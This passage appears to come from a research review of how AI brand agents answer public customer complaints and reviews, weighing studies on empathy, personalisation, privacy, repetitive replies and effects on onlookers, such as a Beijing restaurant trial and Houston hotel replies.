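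Wenger and colleagues also asked how much effort had gone into each reply. Participants thought the AI replies had taken more effort, even though they knew AI had written them. Replies that seemed to have taken more effort also seemed more empathetic. This doesn't fit well with the idea that an AI label lowers trust because customers conclude that nobody made an effort. However, the researchers point out that some participants may have answered as if the AI were a person.

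Others may have judged effort by the length of the message. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that readers may take long messages as a sign of concern. An AI brand agent that answers a post in two lines can't benefit much from this effect.

### Sympathy from a service chatbot

Results about personal support don't transfer easily to complaints. Yin and colleagues found that AI gave more disciplined emotional support than people did and avoided excessive practical suggestions, which they regard as a strength. A friend who responds to bad news with a list of tips can seem not to be listening, but a shop that offers Dana only understanding hasn't answered her complaint.

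Greater perceived empathy doesn't necessarily increase trust either. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026), 52 people chatted with a friendly AI system on five consecutive days and, for comparison, also spent a period writing a journal. They rated technology's empathy at 67.8 after the chats and 51.6 after the journal, but their trust in AI chatbots was almost the same, at 3.30 after the chats and 3.25 after the journal. The study is small, but its margin of error allows for a gain in trust of at most about a third of a standard deviation. The participants were chatting for company, so none needed the AI system to keep a promise.

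A pilot survey of 50 people who had used shopping chatbots had a similar result. Those who found the chatbot useful trusted it more, but its perceived empathy had no significant relationship with trust. A sample this small can easily miss a moderate effect, and the survey can't show whether usefulness caused the trust. Still, the result is plausible for customers who mostly want to track a parcel.

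The evidence on satisfaction is more favourable. *Emotional artificial intelligence* (Rohden and Espartel, 2026) reports three experiments with 643 people in total. Participants found empathetic chatbots warmer and more competent. They were also more satisfied with them and more willing to recommend the service.

The first of these experiments tested something closer to friendliness than to empathy. Researchers asked 108 people in Portugal to imagine tracking a parcel. One group read a chatbot message that only told them to type the parcel number, while the other group's message began by saying that the chatbot hoped to help. Nobody in the scenario was upset, so the chatbot had no emotion to recognise. The result is a good argument for a pleasant tone in routine messages, but it can't show how an angry customer would react to sympathy.

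The effect of an empathetic reply seems to depend heavily on what upset the customer. *Chatbot Empathy in Customer Service* reports laboratory experiments in which a chatbot responded to customers who had a bad experience with a product or service. When it expressed empathy, it seemed warmer, and people rated the service more highly. When the chatbot itself had failed, expressing empathy made it seem less competent, and people rated the service lower. The researchers call their evidence suggestive, so the exact conditions under which empathy helps or hurts are uncertain.

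Dana could run into both cases in one conversation. If the agent says it is sorry the shop sent two left boots, it is sympathizing about the warehouse's mistake. But suppose the agent misses her sarcasm and thanks her for the lovely feedback. If she protests and it replies that this must be frustrating, the reply would mainly remind her that the agent caused the frustration. The agent would do better to answer the complaint it missed.

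Customers' expectations may matter too. Georgia Tech (2022) describes customer-service experiments in which people appreciated positive emotion from an AI agent only if they expected it. Those experiments came before ChatGPT and similar tools were widely used, which may have changed what people expect. They also tested cheerfulness rather than concern, and cheerfulness is a riskier response to a complaint.

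### Emotional wording in replies to complaints

Two studies looked at Twitter replies, which are closer to what a company has to write in public, although neither tested AI-written replies. In *Responding effectively to customer feedback on Twitter*, Fuoli, Clarke and colleagues (2020) used software to find which language features tended to occur together in 10,204 replies from six company accounts, including Apple Support, TomTom and Waze. They then tested the resulting styles in an experiment on replies to complaints.

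An "affective" style got the best response, whether the reply was formal or informal. This style uses words that show the writer's attitude or add emphasis, such as "unfortunately" or "really". The finding is useful because earlier advice to companies dealt mostly with formality, and the research on formality was contradictory.

The other study, *Using Speech Acts to Elicit Positive Emotions for Complainants on Social Media* (Argyris, Monu and colleagues, 2021), measured how real customers responded in 34,709 exchanges with 34 customer-care accounts. Each exchange consisted of an agent's tweet and the customer's next tweet. Software classified the agent's wording in two ways and labeled the customer's reply positive, neutral or negative.

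The first classification separated personal wording from scripted wording. A personal reply mentions the customer's faulty gearbox, while a scripted one invites anyone with further questions to get in touch. The second separated closed statements, which tell customers what the company can offer, from replies that invite an answer, such as asking what customers think of the offer. Personal wording and closed statements were each associated with more positive responses, but when agents combined the two, the advantages of each weakened.

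This is surprising, since we might expect two helpful features to help more together. A possible reason comes from the theory of language behind the study, which classes personal, closed statements as "expressions". In an expression, such as one of sympathy, speakers reveal their own feelings without inviting the listener to respond. "We're so sorry this happened with your boots, Dana" is an expression in this sense. It is about Dana, but it doesn't ask her to do anything or promise her anything.

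The data can't confirm that explanation, because the software didn't classify replies by whether they were sympathetic. "Your right boot will arrive on Thursday" is also personal and closed, and it would presumably please Dana without expressing any sympathy. The results for closed statements may also reflect timing more than tone, because agents often ask questions at the start of a case and make statements once they have solved it, when customers are more likely to reply with thanks. Argyris and colleagues also counted only exchanges in which the customer wrote back, which leaves out anyone who gave up after reading a sympathetic reply.

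### When concern without a remedy seems insincere

Sympathy alone is sometimes enough. A passenger who posts that the crew were rude last month may want an acknowledgement more than a voucher. *Feeling Heard*, an interview study of listening at work, found that conversation was enough for some speakers, while others needed the listener to act because they were trying to get something done. Most customers who complain about orders, bills or faults also need the company to act.

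If a customer has asked for something specific, a reply that only expresses concern shows that the company understood the request and didn't answer it. This can look worse when the agent describes the problem accurately. A vague "sorry to hear that" might come from someone who hasn't read the post properly. But if the reply correctly mentions two left boots, a ruined weekend and a birthday without offering a solution, Dana is left to wonder why the shop hasn't offered her a replacement.

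Hu and colleagues found that the tone of agents' replies accounted for only 15% of the variation in how customers' satisfaction changed, and they thought satisfaction might depend more on whether the company had fixed the problem. In the food-delivery experiment by Hao and colleagues, most of the AI's apologies came with an offer of compensation, so their high ratings don't show that an apology alone is enough.

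Companies often can't give a remedy in the first public reply because they need the customer's details. Einwiller and Steilen, as summarised by Fuoli and colleagues, found that companies most often responded to complaints on Facebook and Twitter by asking for more information, which customers tended to receive badly. Customers reacted better to offers to correct the problem, but these were less common. An agent could combine the two by asking for the order number and explaining that the shop needs it to send the right boot. This commits the shop to a replacement, so the agent should say it only if the shop's rules allow one.

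The choice of words matters more when customers know that AI is replying. In the second experiment by Festor and colleagues, the AI label lowered ratings of shared emotion, the part of empathy that software can least claim to have. If an AI brand agent writes "I know exactly how you feel", the customer may object that it doesn't. A reply such as "Two left boots are no use to you" recognises the problem without claiming any feeling.

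None of the Twitter studies varied sympathy and solutions separately, so how much each adds to trust is still partly guesswork. A company could test this by randomly adding a sentence of concern to half of the replies that offer a solution and half of those that can only ask for details. It would then have to ask customers whether they trusted it, preferably after any promised replacement was due to arrive.

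## Does personalising a reply help?

Personalisation probably helps when it means answering the customer's specific point. Much less evidence supports using the customer's name or a conversational tone. Drawing on purchase history can put off people who already worry about privacy. Most of the studies concern replies written by people, on Twitter, on hotel review sites or in imagined scenarios. The experiments in which AI used personal data took place in private chats and a simulated group discussion, and none involved a company's own customers.

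Dana's shop could personalise its answer to her post about two left boots in four ways.

| Kind of personalisation | Possible reply | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Hi Dana, sorry about that. Please send us a direct message." | Her profile name |
| Specific point | "Two left boots is our mistake. Send us your order number and we'll post you a right one." | Her post and the returns policy |
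| Tone | "Oh no, two lefts don't make a right! Message us and we'll fix it." | Her post, including the sarcasm |
| Purchase history | "You ordered the brown ankle boots in size 39 on 3 May, your third pair this year. A right boot is on its way." | Her order records |

These kinds of personalisation overlap, since the joke works only if the agent has understood the complaint. The name is the easiest to add, because software can put "Hi Dana" in front of any reply without processing her post.

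### Using the customer's name

The best-known figures come from Twitter, which wanted companies to use it for customer service. In the mid-2010s it surveyed 14,000 people who had recently contacted a brand's support account. According to MarTech's *Twitter's Advice For Better Customer Service*, 77% of customers were likely to recommend the brand if the conversation had included their name and the employee's signature. When it wasn't personalised in this way, 66% were unlikely to do so.

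At most 34% of the second group were likely to recommend the brand, so the gap is at least 43 percentage points. That is far too large to be the effect of a name, judging by the modest rise in follow-up when Southwest's agents began signing with their names. Twitter's other figures are also much smaller, with customers 22% more likely to be satisfied after a personal conversation and 19% more likely to reach a resolution.

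The results for friendliness were almost the same as for names. Among people who remembered a friendly exchange, 76% were likely to recommend the brand, and among those who remembered an unfriendly one, 82% were unlikely to. The same good employees probably used names, were friendly and fixed the problem, and satisfied customers probably remembered the whole exchange favourably. The survey also combined the customer's name with the employee's signature, so it can't show the effect of using the customer's name alone.

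### Answering the point the customer raised

There is better evidence for replies that stay on the customer's topic. *Why Not All Managerial Responses Are Created Equal* reports an experiment in which people read online reviews with replies from the business. Readers trusted the business more and were more inclined to buy when the reply addressed the review's topic.

In the same experiment, on-topic replies to positive reviews seemed to work partly by helping readers judge the business and partly by making them feel that somebody was there. With negative reviews, only the feeling that somebody was there mattered. If that is right, labelling a reply as AI-written could remove some of the benefit, particularly for complaints, although the experiment didn't test this.

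Hotels show a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Palese, Piccoli and Lui (2021), in *Effective use of online review systems*, used software to measure how closely hotels' replies matched the topics of their guests' reviews. Specific replies were more effective than generic ones, and hotels with closer matches performed better against their competitors. The replies may not have caused the better performance, since a well-run hotel may have both better rooms and a manager who reads reviews properly. Kim's 2022 dissertation, *Strategic Use of Topic-Congruent Managerial Responses in Online Review Systems*, links on-topic replies to better financial results and adds two experiments. But Piccoli co-wrote the 2021 study and chaired Kim's dissertation committee, so the two sets of findings are not fully independent.

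Evidence from a real chatbot is weaker. Astvansh's *Insights from Customers’ Chats with Bots and Human Agents* uses about 479,000 private chats from September 2020 to August 2021, supplied by an American shoe retailer. The retailer's bot was a basic question-and-answer program. Software classified the main topic of each side's messages as orders, accounts or payments. The employee's main topic matched the customer's in 57.8% of chats, and the bot's in 42.9%.

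Astvansh concludes that matching the topic boosts engagement, measured as the average number of seconds a customer took between messages. The evidence is that adding topic matching to a model that predicts this number reduced its typical error from 12.86 to 12.76 seconds. This improvement is too small to tell us much, and it doesn't show whether customers with a matching topic replied faster or slower. It also isn't clear which would be better, since a customer may reply quickly because they are interested or angry, and slowly because they are looking for a receipt.

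The study also found that employees matched the customer's wording more closely than the bot did. That comparison used only chats that the bot had passed to an employee, which must include many that the bot had misunderstood. Current language models would almost certainly stay on topic better. They restate the customer's problem almost automatically, which causes a different difficulty when many customers write in.

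### Adapting the tone

The two Dutch experiments on tone don't show that a conversational style works, though they are often cited as support for it. In *Responding to online complaints in webcare by public organizations*, Jacobs and Liebrecht (2022) adapted a real Twitter exchange between a passenger and the Dutch railways about a train that never arrived. They randomly assigned 424 adults to read a corporate or a conversational version. The conversational replies greeted the passenger by name, carried an employee's initials and expressed sympathy. They also included an "oh my" and a sad face, and wished the passenger a nice day anyway.

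Participants then rated whether the railways had "communicated in a human way". The conversational version scored 4.84 out of 7 and the corporate version 4.90. The six features added to make the reply sound human did not make it seem more so, perhaps because people regard any reply as human.

The researchers therefore regrouped participants by how human they had rated the reply. Anyone who gave a score of 5 or more counted as having read a human-sounding reply, whichever version they had seen. People in this group thought better of the railways, but the groups were no longer randomly assigned, and someone who already likes the railways may well find their tweets more human.

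Judging by the researchers' own figures, most of the difference in opinion probably existed before anyone read a reply. Jacobs and Liebrecht tracked the opinions of 203 participants who returned a week later to read a second exchange. After the first exchange, the 144 who perceived a human tone rated the railways' reputation at 5.09, and the other 59 rated it at 3.81, a gap of 1.28 points. The average for all 203 had fallen by only 0.07 points since before they read anything, and Jacobs and Liebrecht attribute the fall to the smaller group. If the larger group's rating didn't change, the smaller group's fell by about 0.24 points. Roughly 1.04 points of the gap, or four-fifths, would therefore have existed before anyone read a reply.

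In the second experiment, some participants imagined being the passenger and others only read the exchange, but the two groups' responses did not clearly differ. Earlier research that Jacobs and Liebrecht cite, however, found that people with a lot at stake preferred a corporate tone.

In a study of AI-generated review replies in tourism, Ali, Kasturiratne and colleagues (2026) found that the replies influenced tourists' sentiment mainly by showing that the organisation was paying attention, and much less through finer points of style. Fuoli and colleagues did find that wording with some attitude worked better on Twitter, whether it was formal or informal. But all of this research compares one tone with another, and none of it tests an agent that adapts to each customer, for example by joking with a sarcastic customer and writing plainly to the next. Joking with sarcastic customers is also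 risky, because they are often angry.

### Purchase history and profile data

Using a customer's data can make a message more relevant, but it also reminds the customer how much the company knows. Kim and Han (2025), in *Triggering the Personalization Backfire Effect*, tested this trade-off on 360 people in South Korea. Participants imagined being regular customers of a supermarket. They read a news article about either data breaches or interior design, and then a text message offering a coupon. They then rated how inclined they were to buy on a scale from 1 to 7.

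| Message | After design article | After data-breach article | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 5.79 | 5.45 | −0.34 |
| Mentions shops near the customer | 6.23 | 5.91 | −0.32 |
| Mentions name, location, last visit and amount spent | 6.43 | 5.58 | −0.85 |

The most detailed message did best when people had been reading about interior design. After the article on data breaches, it did no better or worse than the generic message, so Kim and Han's description of this as a backfire effect is a little strong. In their abstract, they say the detailed message was significantly less effective than the one about nearby shops, but in their results they call it only "directionally lower". The experiment can't show which detail bothered people, because the message added a name, a visit and a sum of money at once.

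It also concerned unsolicited advertising. A customer with a complaint expects the company to look up the order, and may be annoyed if it doesn't.

A recent AI study found less unease about personalisation. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot used a summary of a long personal questionnaire, another's used summaries of the previous days' conversations, and a third's used no personal data. People clearly noticed the personalisation, but it didn't significantly change how useful, competent or creepy they found the chatbot, how close they felt to it or how much they regretted sharing information. All three groups found the chatbot more useful over time, so a company that tested personalisation without a comparison group could wrongly credit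 it for the improvement.

After the first session, however, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The researchers acknowledge that this may be due to the instructions on how to tailor answers, which were the same for both personalised chatbots. They also suggest that a chatbot which seems to know you too soon feels presumptuous, though this can't fully explain the result, because the chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember on the first day. A company could make the same mistake by telling its agent to "be personal" with a customer it knows nothing about.

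How an agent mentions what it knows may also matter. Cox, Lee and Ooi (2023), in *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions*, had 169 people talk to a simple chatbot about flossing once a week for three weeks. They found it more engaging and more intelligent when it referred to what they had told it before. When it quoted them word for word, they were also more concerned that it was collecting too much information. Paraphrasing brought the same benefits with less sign of concern. Average concern was low in every group, though flossing is not a very sensitive subject. Neither kind of reference made people more eager to keep using the chatbot.

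These benefits and drawbacks may roughly cancel out. In a 2026 survey on shopping with conversational AI, *When Trust and Privacy Pull in Opposite Directions*, people who found the AI more personalised also found it more useful and trusted it more, but worried more about privacy. Combined, these links amounted to no clear association between personalisation and intention to buy. The figures are correlations, so they have the same weakness as the survey by Jesus and colleagues.

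When a customer complains, the useful details are usually the ones that change what the company does next. The shop needs Dana's order number and shoe size to send her the right boot. Telling her that this is her third pair of the year doesn't get the boot to her any sooner, and it shows her that a person or a program has been counting her purchases.

### Helpful in private, harmful in public

In a direct message, "brown ankle boots, size 39, ordered on 3 May" saves Dana some typing and confirms that the agent has found the right order. In a public reply, her colleagues can see what she buys, and if the boots were a present, the recipient may see it too. Mistakes are also more serious in public. An agent that confuses two customers called Dana can apologise in a private chat, but in a public reply it has already published a stranger's purchase. Leaking personal data is also a legal risk.

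A public reply can feel intrusive even if it contains no personal data. Demmers, van Dolen and Weltevreden (2018), in *Handling Consumer Messages on Social Networking Sites*, asked 1,260 people to imagine posting on Twitter about a late or unexpectedly fast delivery. Some posts tagged the retailer and others only mentioned its name. When the post had tagged the retailer, a reply raised satisfaction from 4.00 to 4.40 out of 7. When it hadn't, satisfaction was 4.14 with a reply and 4.34 without one, a difference that could be due to chance. The reply was worded the same in both cases, but people who hadn't tagged the retailer felt more strongly that it had invaded their privacy.

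A second experiment with 459 people suggested that a useful enough reply can make up for this. Dana invited an answer by tagging her shop, but she didn't invite it to discuss her account publicly.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of AI sharing personal details in front of others, reported in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*. They gave 450 people an AI agent that spoke on their behalf in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives. Participants had first supplied real personal information, including things they didn't want the others to know. They trusted the agent least, and worried most about privacy, when it could use all of this information. When it could use only what they were willing to share, they trusted it almost as much as an agent with no personal data. So people objected mainly to the sensitive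 details, and a company may be able to include harmless ones in its replies.

Some participants approved every message before the agent sent it, while others approved only those that software had flagged as sensitive. The second group felt more in control and were better at spotting leaks. An employee who approves forty AI-drafted replies in a row may overlook the one that contains a home address, and a warning on that draft might work better than requiring someone to check every draft. However, the participants were protecting their own secrets, and an employee may be less alert to leaks of a customer's.

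### When everyone gets the same personal reply

An AI reply can look personal because it restates what the customer wrote, but this habit is one of the most uniform features of AI replies. In a second study of emotional support on Reddit, Gueorguieva and colleagues had three newer models answer 1,000 posts. Between 95% and nearly 100% of each model's replies paraphrased the post. Between 62% and 88% opened with the familiar paraphrase and reassurance before moving on to advice, compared with only 12% of the top-rated human replies to the same posts.

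If brand replies were equally uniform, someone reading ten of them on a company's page would see the same pattern six to nine times, compared with about once if people like those Reddit users had written them. Replies to complaints are shorter and have a different purpose, so the real figures for brand replies may be lower.

Switching to another AI supplier might not make a brand's replies much more distinctive. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reviews research in which language models repeated themselves on open-ended tasks and gave answers very similar to those of other models. Two rival shoe shops using different software could therefore send a customer nearly the same apology.

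Whether customers notice is less certain. The readers in these empathy studies judged replies one at a time, and Villanova's finding that people often can't recognise an AI reply doesn't show how they would react to a whole page of replies. However, a Twitter researcher told MarTech that people in Twitter's focus groups checked how a brand treated others before contacting it. In a BrightLocal survey reported in DesignRush's *Google Tests AI Review Responses as 97% of Consumers Rely on Reviews*, half of consumers said templated or generic replies put them off. In the same survey, 80% said they were more likely to use a business that answers all its reviews, which is hard for a small business to do without some kind of template. Google is testing a tool that drafts these answers for businesses to edit and post.

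Personal details probably lose much of their value once readers notice that the replies follow a template. A reply that mentions "Dana" and "two left boots" starts to look like a filled-in form when it appears next to one that mentions "Omar" and "broken kettle". If AI replies work mainly by showing that the company is paying attention, as Ali and colleagues found, visible repetition would weaken that impression.

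A company could show its agent the most recent replies it has sent and tell it not to reuse their phrases. This would hide the repetition without giving customers any more information. Some replies should also be similar, since two customers with the same problem deserve the same remedy. The details worth varying are those that differ between cases, such as what went wrong, what the company will do about it and by when.

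## How do public AI replies affect people who only read them?

Onlookers probably judge a company by its public replies, and a trial on a food-delivery platform suggests that changing how AI words them can increase sales. But the reported increase is too large to take at face value, and there seems to be no study of whether onlookers buy more after reading AI replies than after reading employees' replies. Much of the other evidence comes from hotel reviews answered by people rather than AI, or from imagined scenarios. Field studies on social networks either examine automated replies together with other changes or don't involve a company answering its customers.

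### Why onlookers matter

Thousands of people can read a single public complaint. *Automated Comment Moderation Enhances Social Media Advertising Performance* (Park and De Freitas, 2026) describes a Facebook and Instagram campaign that reached 488,581 people and drew 31 comments, about one for every 16,000 people. Most of those people surely never opened the comments, but if even one in a hundred did, readers outnumbered comments by more than 150 to one.

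Onlookers can use a company's public reply to guess how the company would treat them. If a shop settles a customer's complaint in private messages, onlookers don't see the outcome. They can judge only whether the shop answered the customer respectfully and gave a straight explanation. Researchers call this kind of treatment "interactional justice".

It may therefore help to resolve complaints publicly. *Social media marketing communication and its impact on consumer reactions* (Stuhldreier, 2026), a doctoral thesis that reviews this research, cites work by Hogreve and colleagues in which resolving a complaint publicly made other users more inclined to buy from the company and to recommend it. Once Dana's boot is in the post, the shop could say so under her complaint.

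### AI replies at a Beijing restaurant chain

The best evidence on how AI replies affect onlookers comes from a restaurant chain in Beijing that sells through an online delivery platform. Only people who have ordered can post a review there, but anyone browsing a restaurant can read the latest reviews and replies. The chain already used an AI system to write and automatically publish a reply to each review. Zhang, Yan and Gu (2026), in *How Does Authenticity Observed from Service Provider–Consumer Interactions Affect Consumer Engagement*, gave 20 restaurants a customised version instructed to write "authentic" replies, while 10 others kept the standard one.

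The instructions drew on a theory that divides authenticity into six parts: accuracy, connectedness, integrity, legitimacy, originality and proficiency. Accuracy, for example, means dealing with the customer's concern openly and reliably. The paper prints neither the instructions nor any of the replies, so we can only guess how the replies changed. A complaint about cold noodles might have received "Thank you for your feedback, we will keep improving" before the change, and an admission that the noodles had stood on the counter too long after it.

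The researchers compared the two months before the change with the four months after it, using difference-in-differences on the logarithms of each restaurant's daily figures. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of an estimate and subtracting 1 gives the percentage change.

| Outcome | Estimate in logarithms | e to that power | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to the ordering page | 0.375 | 1.455 | 45% |
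| Orders | 0.356 | 1.428 | 43% |
| Sales | 0.333 | 1.395 | 40% |

These increases are relative to the 10 restaurants that kept the standard replies.

Zhang, Yan and Gu also tested whether the effect depended on what had gone wrong for earlier customers. For each restaurant, they checked whether any of the five latest reviews rated taste, packaging or delivery at three or less. The next table converts their estimates in the same way.

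| Low ratings among the five latest reviews | Visits | Orders | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +33% | +28% | +22% |
| Taste only | +50% | +46% | +43% |
| Packaging only | +45% | +42% | +39% |
| Delivery only | +25% | +23% | +18% |

The gains were larger after faults that customers would blame on the restaurant. This makes sense because an honest answer about bad noodles shows the next customer that the restaurant admits its mistakes, while an apology for a late courier reveals little about the restaurant. After a delivery fault, the extra gain was absent, but the new replies were still associated with about 18% higher sales, so the estimates don't support the abstract's claim that the effect "disappears" when the fault lies elsewhere.

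The first row is harder to explain because sales rose by 22% even where none of the latest reviews had a low rating. Onlookers there were mostly reading replies to satisfied customers, so admitting mistakes can't explain that part of the gain, which is more than half of the total.

### Reasons to doubt a 40% rise in sales

The researchers call the trial a field experiment, but they didn't assign restaurants at random. The chain wanted certain flagship restaurants among the 20 that got the new replies. Difference-in-differences accounts for flagships always being busier, but not for the possibility that they were about to have a better season. The two groups' weekly figures moved together before the change, which makes the comparison more credible. Afterwards the gap widened steadily. This could mean that more and more people were reading the new replies, or that figures for restaurants in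 different parts of Beijing were diverging for other reasons.

Thirty restaurants is also a small sample. If the reported standard error is right, the rise in sales could be anywhere from about 23% to 58%, and a new office block beside two or three of the flagships could change the result.

Some customers may have switched between branches. Suppose two branches each take 100 orders a day, and ten of those orders move from the branch with standard replies to the one with new replies. The branches now take 90 and 110 orders. The comparison shows a 22% increase (110 ÷ 90 = 1.22), even though the chain still takes 200 orders in total. How often this happened depends on how many customers could order from more than one branch.

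Visits rose by 45% and sales by 40%, so the average visit brought in slightly less money than before, and the new replies apparently didn't make visitors more likely to order. That fits the researchers' account if people read the reviews before opening the ordering page. If they have to open that page to find the reviews, the replies can't explain the increase in visits. A delivery platform may also list popular restaurants higher, which could have turned a small initial gain into a large one.

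An earlier analysis in the same paper gives another reason for doubt. Before the trial, Zhang, Yan and Gu had a language model score the authenticity of the chain's replies from 0 to 1, and compared the scores with sales on 2,013 restaurant-days. A rise from 0 to 1 was associated with a 0.398 increase in log sales. If that relationship is right, the new instructions must have raised the average score by about 0.84 to increase log sales by 0.333. The standard replies would then have averaged at most about 0.16, and the new ones at least about 0.84. The margin of error allows for a smaller improvement, but it would still have to cover about half the scale.

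Better replies plausibly brought in some extra orders, but it is not believable that a change of wording alone raised sales by 40%. Because the trial compares one kind of AI reply with another, it can't show whether the chain would have sold more or less if its managers had written the replies, or how onlookers would have reacted to an AI label. In Villanova's health-care experiments, an AI label lowered readers' satisfaction.

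### Hotel replies that resemble AI

Zhang, Xiang and Zach (2025) compared AI with people indirectly in *Generative AI vs. Humans in Online Hotel Review Management*. They collected 32,129 TripAdvisor reviews of 168 Houston hotels, each with a reply from the hotel's staff, and had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from the early ChatGPT period, answer the same reviews. They then measured how closely each employee's reply resembled the model's and tested whether reviews with more AI-like replies got more "helpful" votes from readers.

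The researchers repeated this at three settings of the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each word. At 0 the model nearly always picks the most likely word, 1 is the default, and 2 is the maximum. The table shows the change in helpful votes when a reply was one standard deviation more similar to the model's.

| Temperature | All reviews | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
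|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −46% | −51% | −6% |
| 1 (default) | −44% | −50% | +1% |
| 2 | +20% | +25% | +3% |

The paper reports the default result as a 58% drop, but it misreads a logarithmic estimate of −0.58 as a percentage. The correct drop is 44%, because e^−0.58 is about 0.56, which leaves 56% of the original value.

Even a 44% drop is small in absolute terms, about four votes per hundred reviews, because the average review had only 0.10 helpful votes. Readers vote on the review, and may do so before the hotel has replied or without reading the reply. The researchers controlled for how long the hotel took to reply, which only partly addresses this problem. Hotels that send formulaic replies may also differ from others in ways that the controls for rating, number of reviews, class and ranking don't capture.

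No reader in this study saw an AI reply. The results show at most that readers found little use in exchanges where an employee wrote a reply much like GPT-3.5's default. For a positive review, such a reply probably thanked the guest and repeated the praise. If a guest praises the rooftop pool and the manager replies that the pool is lovely, the next reader learns nothing from the reply and may feel that the hotel is selling something.

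Zhang, Xiang and Zach suggest that hotels could get better results from higher temperatures or by editing default replies to be more varied. Varying replies is sensible, but a temperature of 2 would be risky. At that setting the model's replies formed a separate cluster from the employees', and some had almost nothing in common with the reply a person had written. The text was probably sometimes off the subject as well as more creative.

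Better instructions may work as well as extra randomness. Zhang, Xiang and Zach contrast their result with an earlier study by Litvin and Tan, who used several rounds of prompts to make GPT's replies less repetitive and found that people who read the replies generally preferred them. Current models follow such instructions much better than GPT-3.5 did, so the drop at default settings is mainly of historical interest. However, a careless company could still publish replies like GPT-3.5's default ones today.

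### Dividing the replies between staff and AI

The evidence so far suggests that AI helps more with answering complaints than praise, though many companies would probably let it thank happy customers and leave complaints to employees. In the experiment by Jia and colleagues, experienced staff answered praise best on their own, but answered complaints best when they had an AI draft to refine. Similarly, in the Houston results, replies that resembled AI were associated with fewer votes only when the review was positive.

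This may be because a good answer to a complaint has several parts, such as an apology, an explanation and an offer to put things right. A model rarely omits one of them, but an employee annoyed by the complaint might. A thank-you message has almost no content, so its value depends on whether somebody meant it.

Refining the draft also matters because an employee can catch false claims that onlookers can't check. According to *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026), models trained on a company's past reviews and replies often invented facts about customers, the firm and the dealings between them. For example, a model trained on many replies in which hotel managers wrote "I have spoken to the housekeeping team" may produce the same sentence when nobody has spoken to the team.

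Following this division strictly would save little work, though. About 88% of the Houston reviews that hotels had answered were positive, so staff would have to write about 88 of every 100 replies themselves and edit the other 12. To save more time, a company would have to use AI for some replies to praise. Jia and colleagues measured satisfaction and intentions to book in an online experiment, so their results can't show how many bookings the company would lose by doing so.

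### Which reviews should a company answer?

Before AI, companies rarely had time to answer everyone, so researchers studied whether to answer complaints or praise first, and they reached different conclusions. Wu, Ye and Chu (2024), in *Soothing the unsatisfied or pleasing the satisfied?*, studied about 804,000 hotel reviews and 393,000 replies, along with the revenue of hotels in Texas from 2001 to 2016. Later ratings and revenue rose when hotels answered more of their positive reviews, but fell at first and then improved when hotels answered more of their negative ones.

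To estimate the effect on ratings, the researchers compared the same hotels on TripAdvisor, where hotels could answer reviews, and Expedia, where they rarely did. This difference-in-differences design removes the effect of changes that influence ratings on both sites, such as renovated rooms. It can't do the same for revenue, because a hotel's revenue can't be neatly split between TripAdvisor readers and Expedia readers.

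Answering complaints can reassure people who are choosing a hotel while also encouraging dissatisfied guests to complain, so the short-term fall in ratings doesn't mean that replies put onlookers off. In laboratory experiments, Wu and colleagues found that people who had had a bad experience were more inclined to post a negative review when they saw the hotel answering many complaints, presumably because they expected complaining to help. Among people with no experience of the hotel, replies to negative reviews reduced the harm those reviews did.

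The extra complaints are a problem because later onlookers read them. Over the whole period, the drawbacks of answering negative reviews outweighed the benefits, according to Stuhldreier's summary of the study.

Most other researchers have reached the opposite conclusion. Stuhldreier lists seven studies of review sites in which answering negative reviews did more good than answering positive ones, and names Wu, Ye and Chu's as the only exception. In one of the seven, Wang and Chaudhry's study of travel websites, replies to positive reviews lowered later ratings. Jeesha and Purani asked onlookers directly in three experiments with 840 participants in all. People generally thought better of a hotel that answered every review, or only the negative ones, than of a hotel that answered only praise or nothing.

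A company that cares mainly about onlookers would therefore do better to start by answering complaints. It should expect more of them for a while, and a dip in its ratings wouldn't prove that the replies have failed. Answering only some complaints is a bad compromise. In a study by Gu and Ye that Stuhldreier describes, customers who saw a hotel answer other people's reviews but not their own complaint were harsher in their next review.

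An AI brand agent lets a brand answer everything, as most consumers in the BrightLocal survey reported by DesignRush would like. But consumers may not act on that preference. Stuhldreier cites a study by Anderson and Han in which hotel revenue rose with the share of reviews answered, but only up to 85%. Hotels that answered a larger share had lower revenue than hotels that answered none. The last few replies seem unlikely to have driven guests away. Perhaps the hotels that answered everything were in trouble, or their replies had become mechanical.

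Wu and colleagues found that replies had less effect on a hotel's ratings when they were very similar to one another or when competing hotels replied a lot. Cheap AI replies make both situations more likely. A hotel that always replies stands out when its competitors never do, but not once they all use the same software. People wrote the replies in this study, so AI replies could lose more or less of their effect.

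### Comment threads on social networks

People visit review sites to decide what to buy, whereas someone scrolling through Facebook may see a complaint about a company they had never thought of using. On social networks, a reply can therefore do harm by drawing attention to the complaint. Stuhldreier describes a study by Golmohammadi and colleagues of 375 large US companies on Twitter, in which answering complaints was associated with lower perceptions of the companies' quality and value. In a smaller experiment by Colliander and colleagues, however, people who followed a well-known brand on Twitter for a week liked it more and were more inclined to buy from it if it replied to comments. Neither study examined AI replies.

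The closest field evidence on automated replies is a four-week test by Park and De Freitas on Facebook and Instagram in 2023. A company selling personal-growth courses ran two identical sets of ads. On one set, BrandBastion's software answered some comments, following the advertiser's rules and guidelines, and hid others, such as spam, hate speech and attacks on the brand. That set led to 22 purchases, and the other led to 15.

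The researchers present this as a substantial gain in return on advertising. But with only 37 purchases in total, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in three. The managed advertisements also had just 16 comments, so very few people can have read an automated reply. Any effect could also have come from hiding comments instead of answering them.

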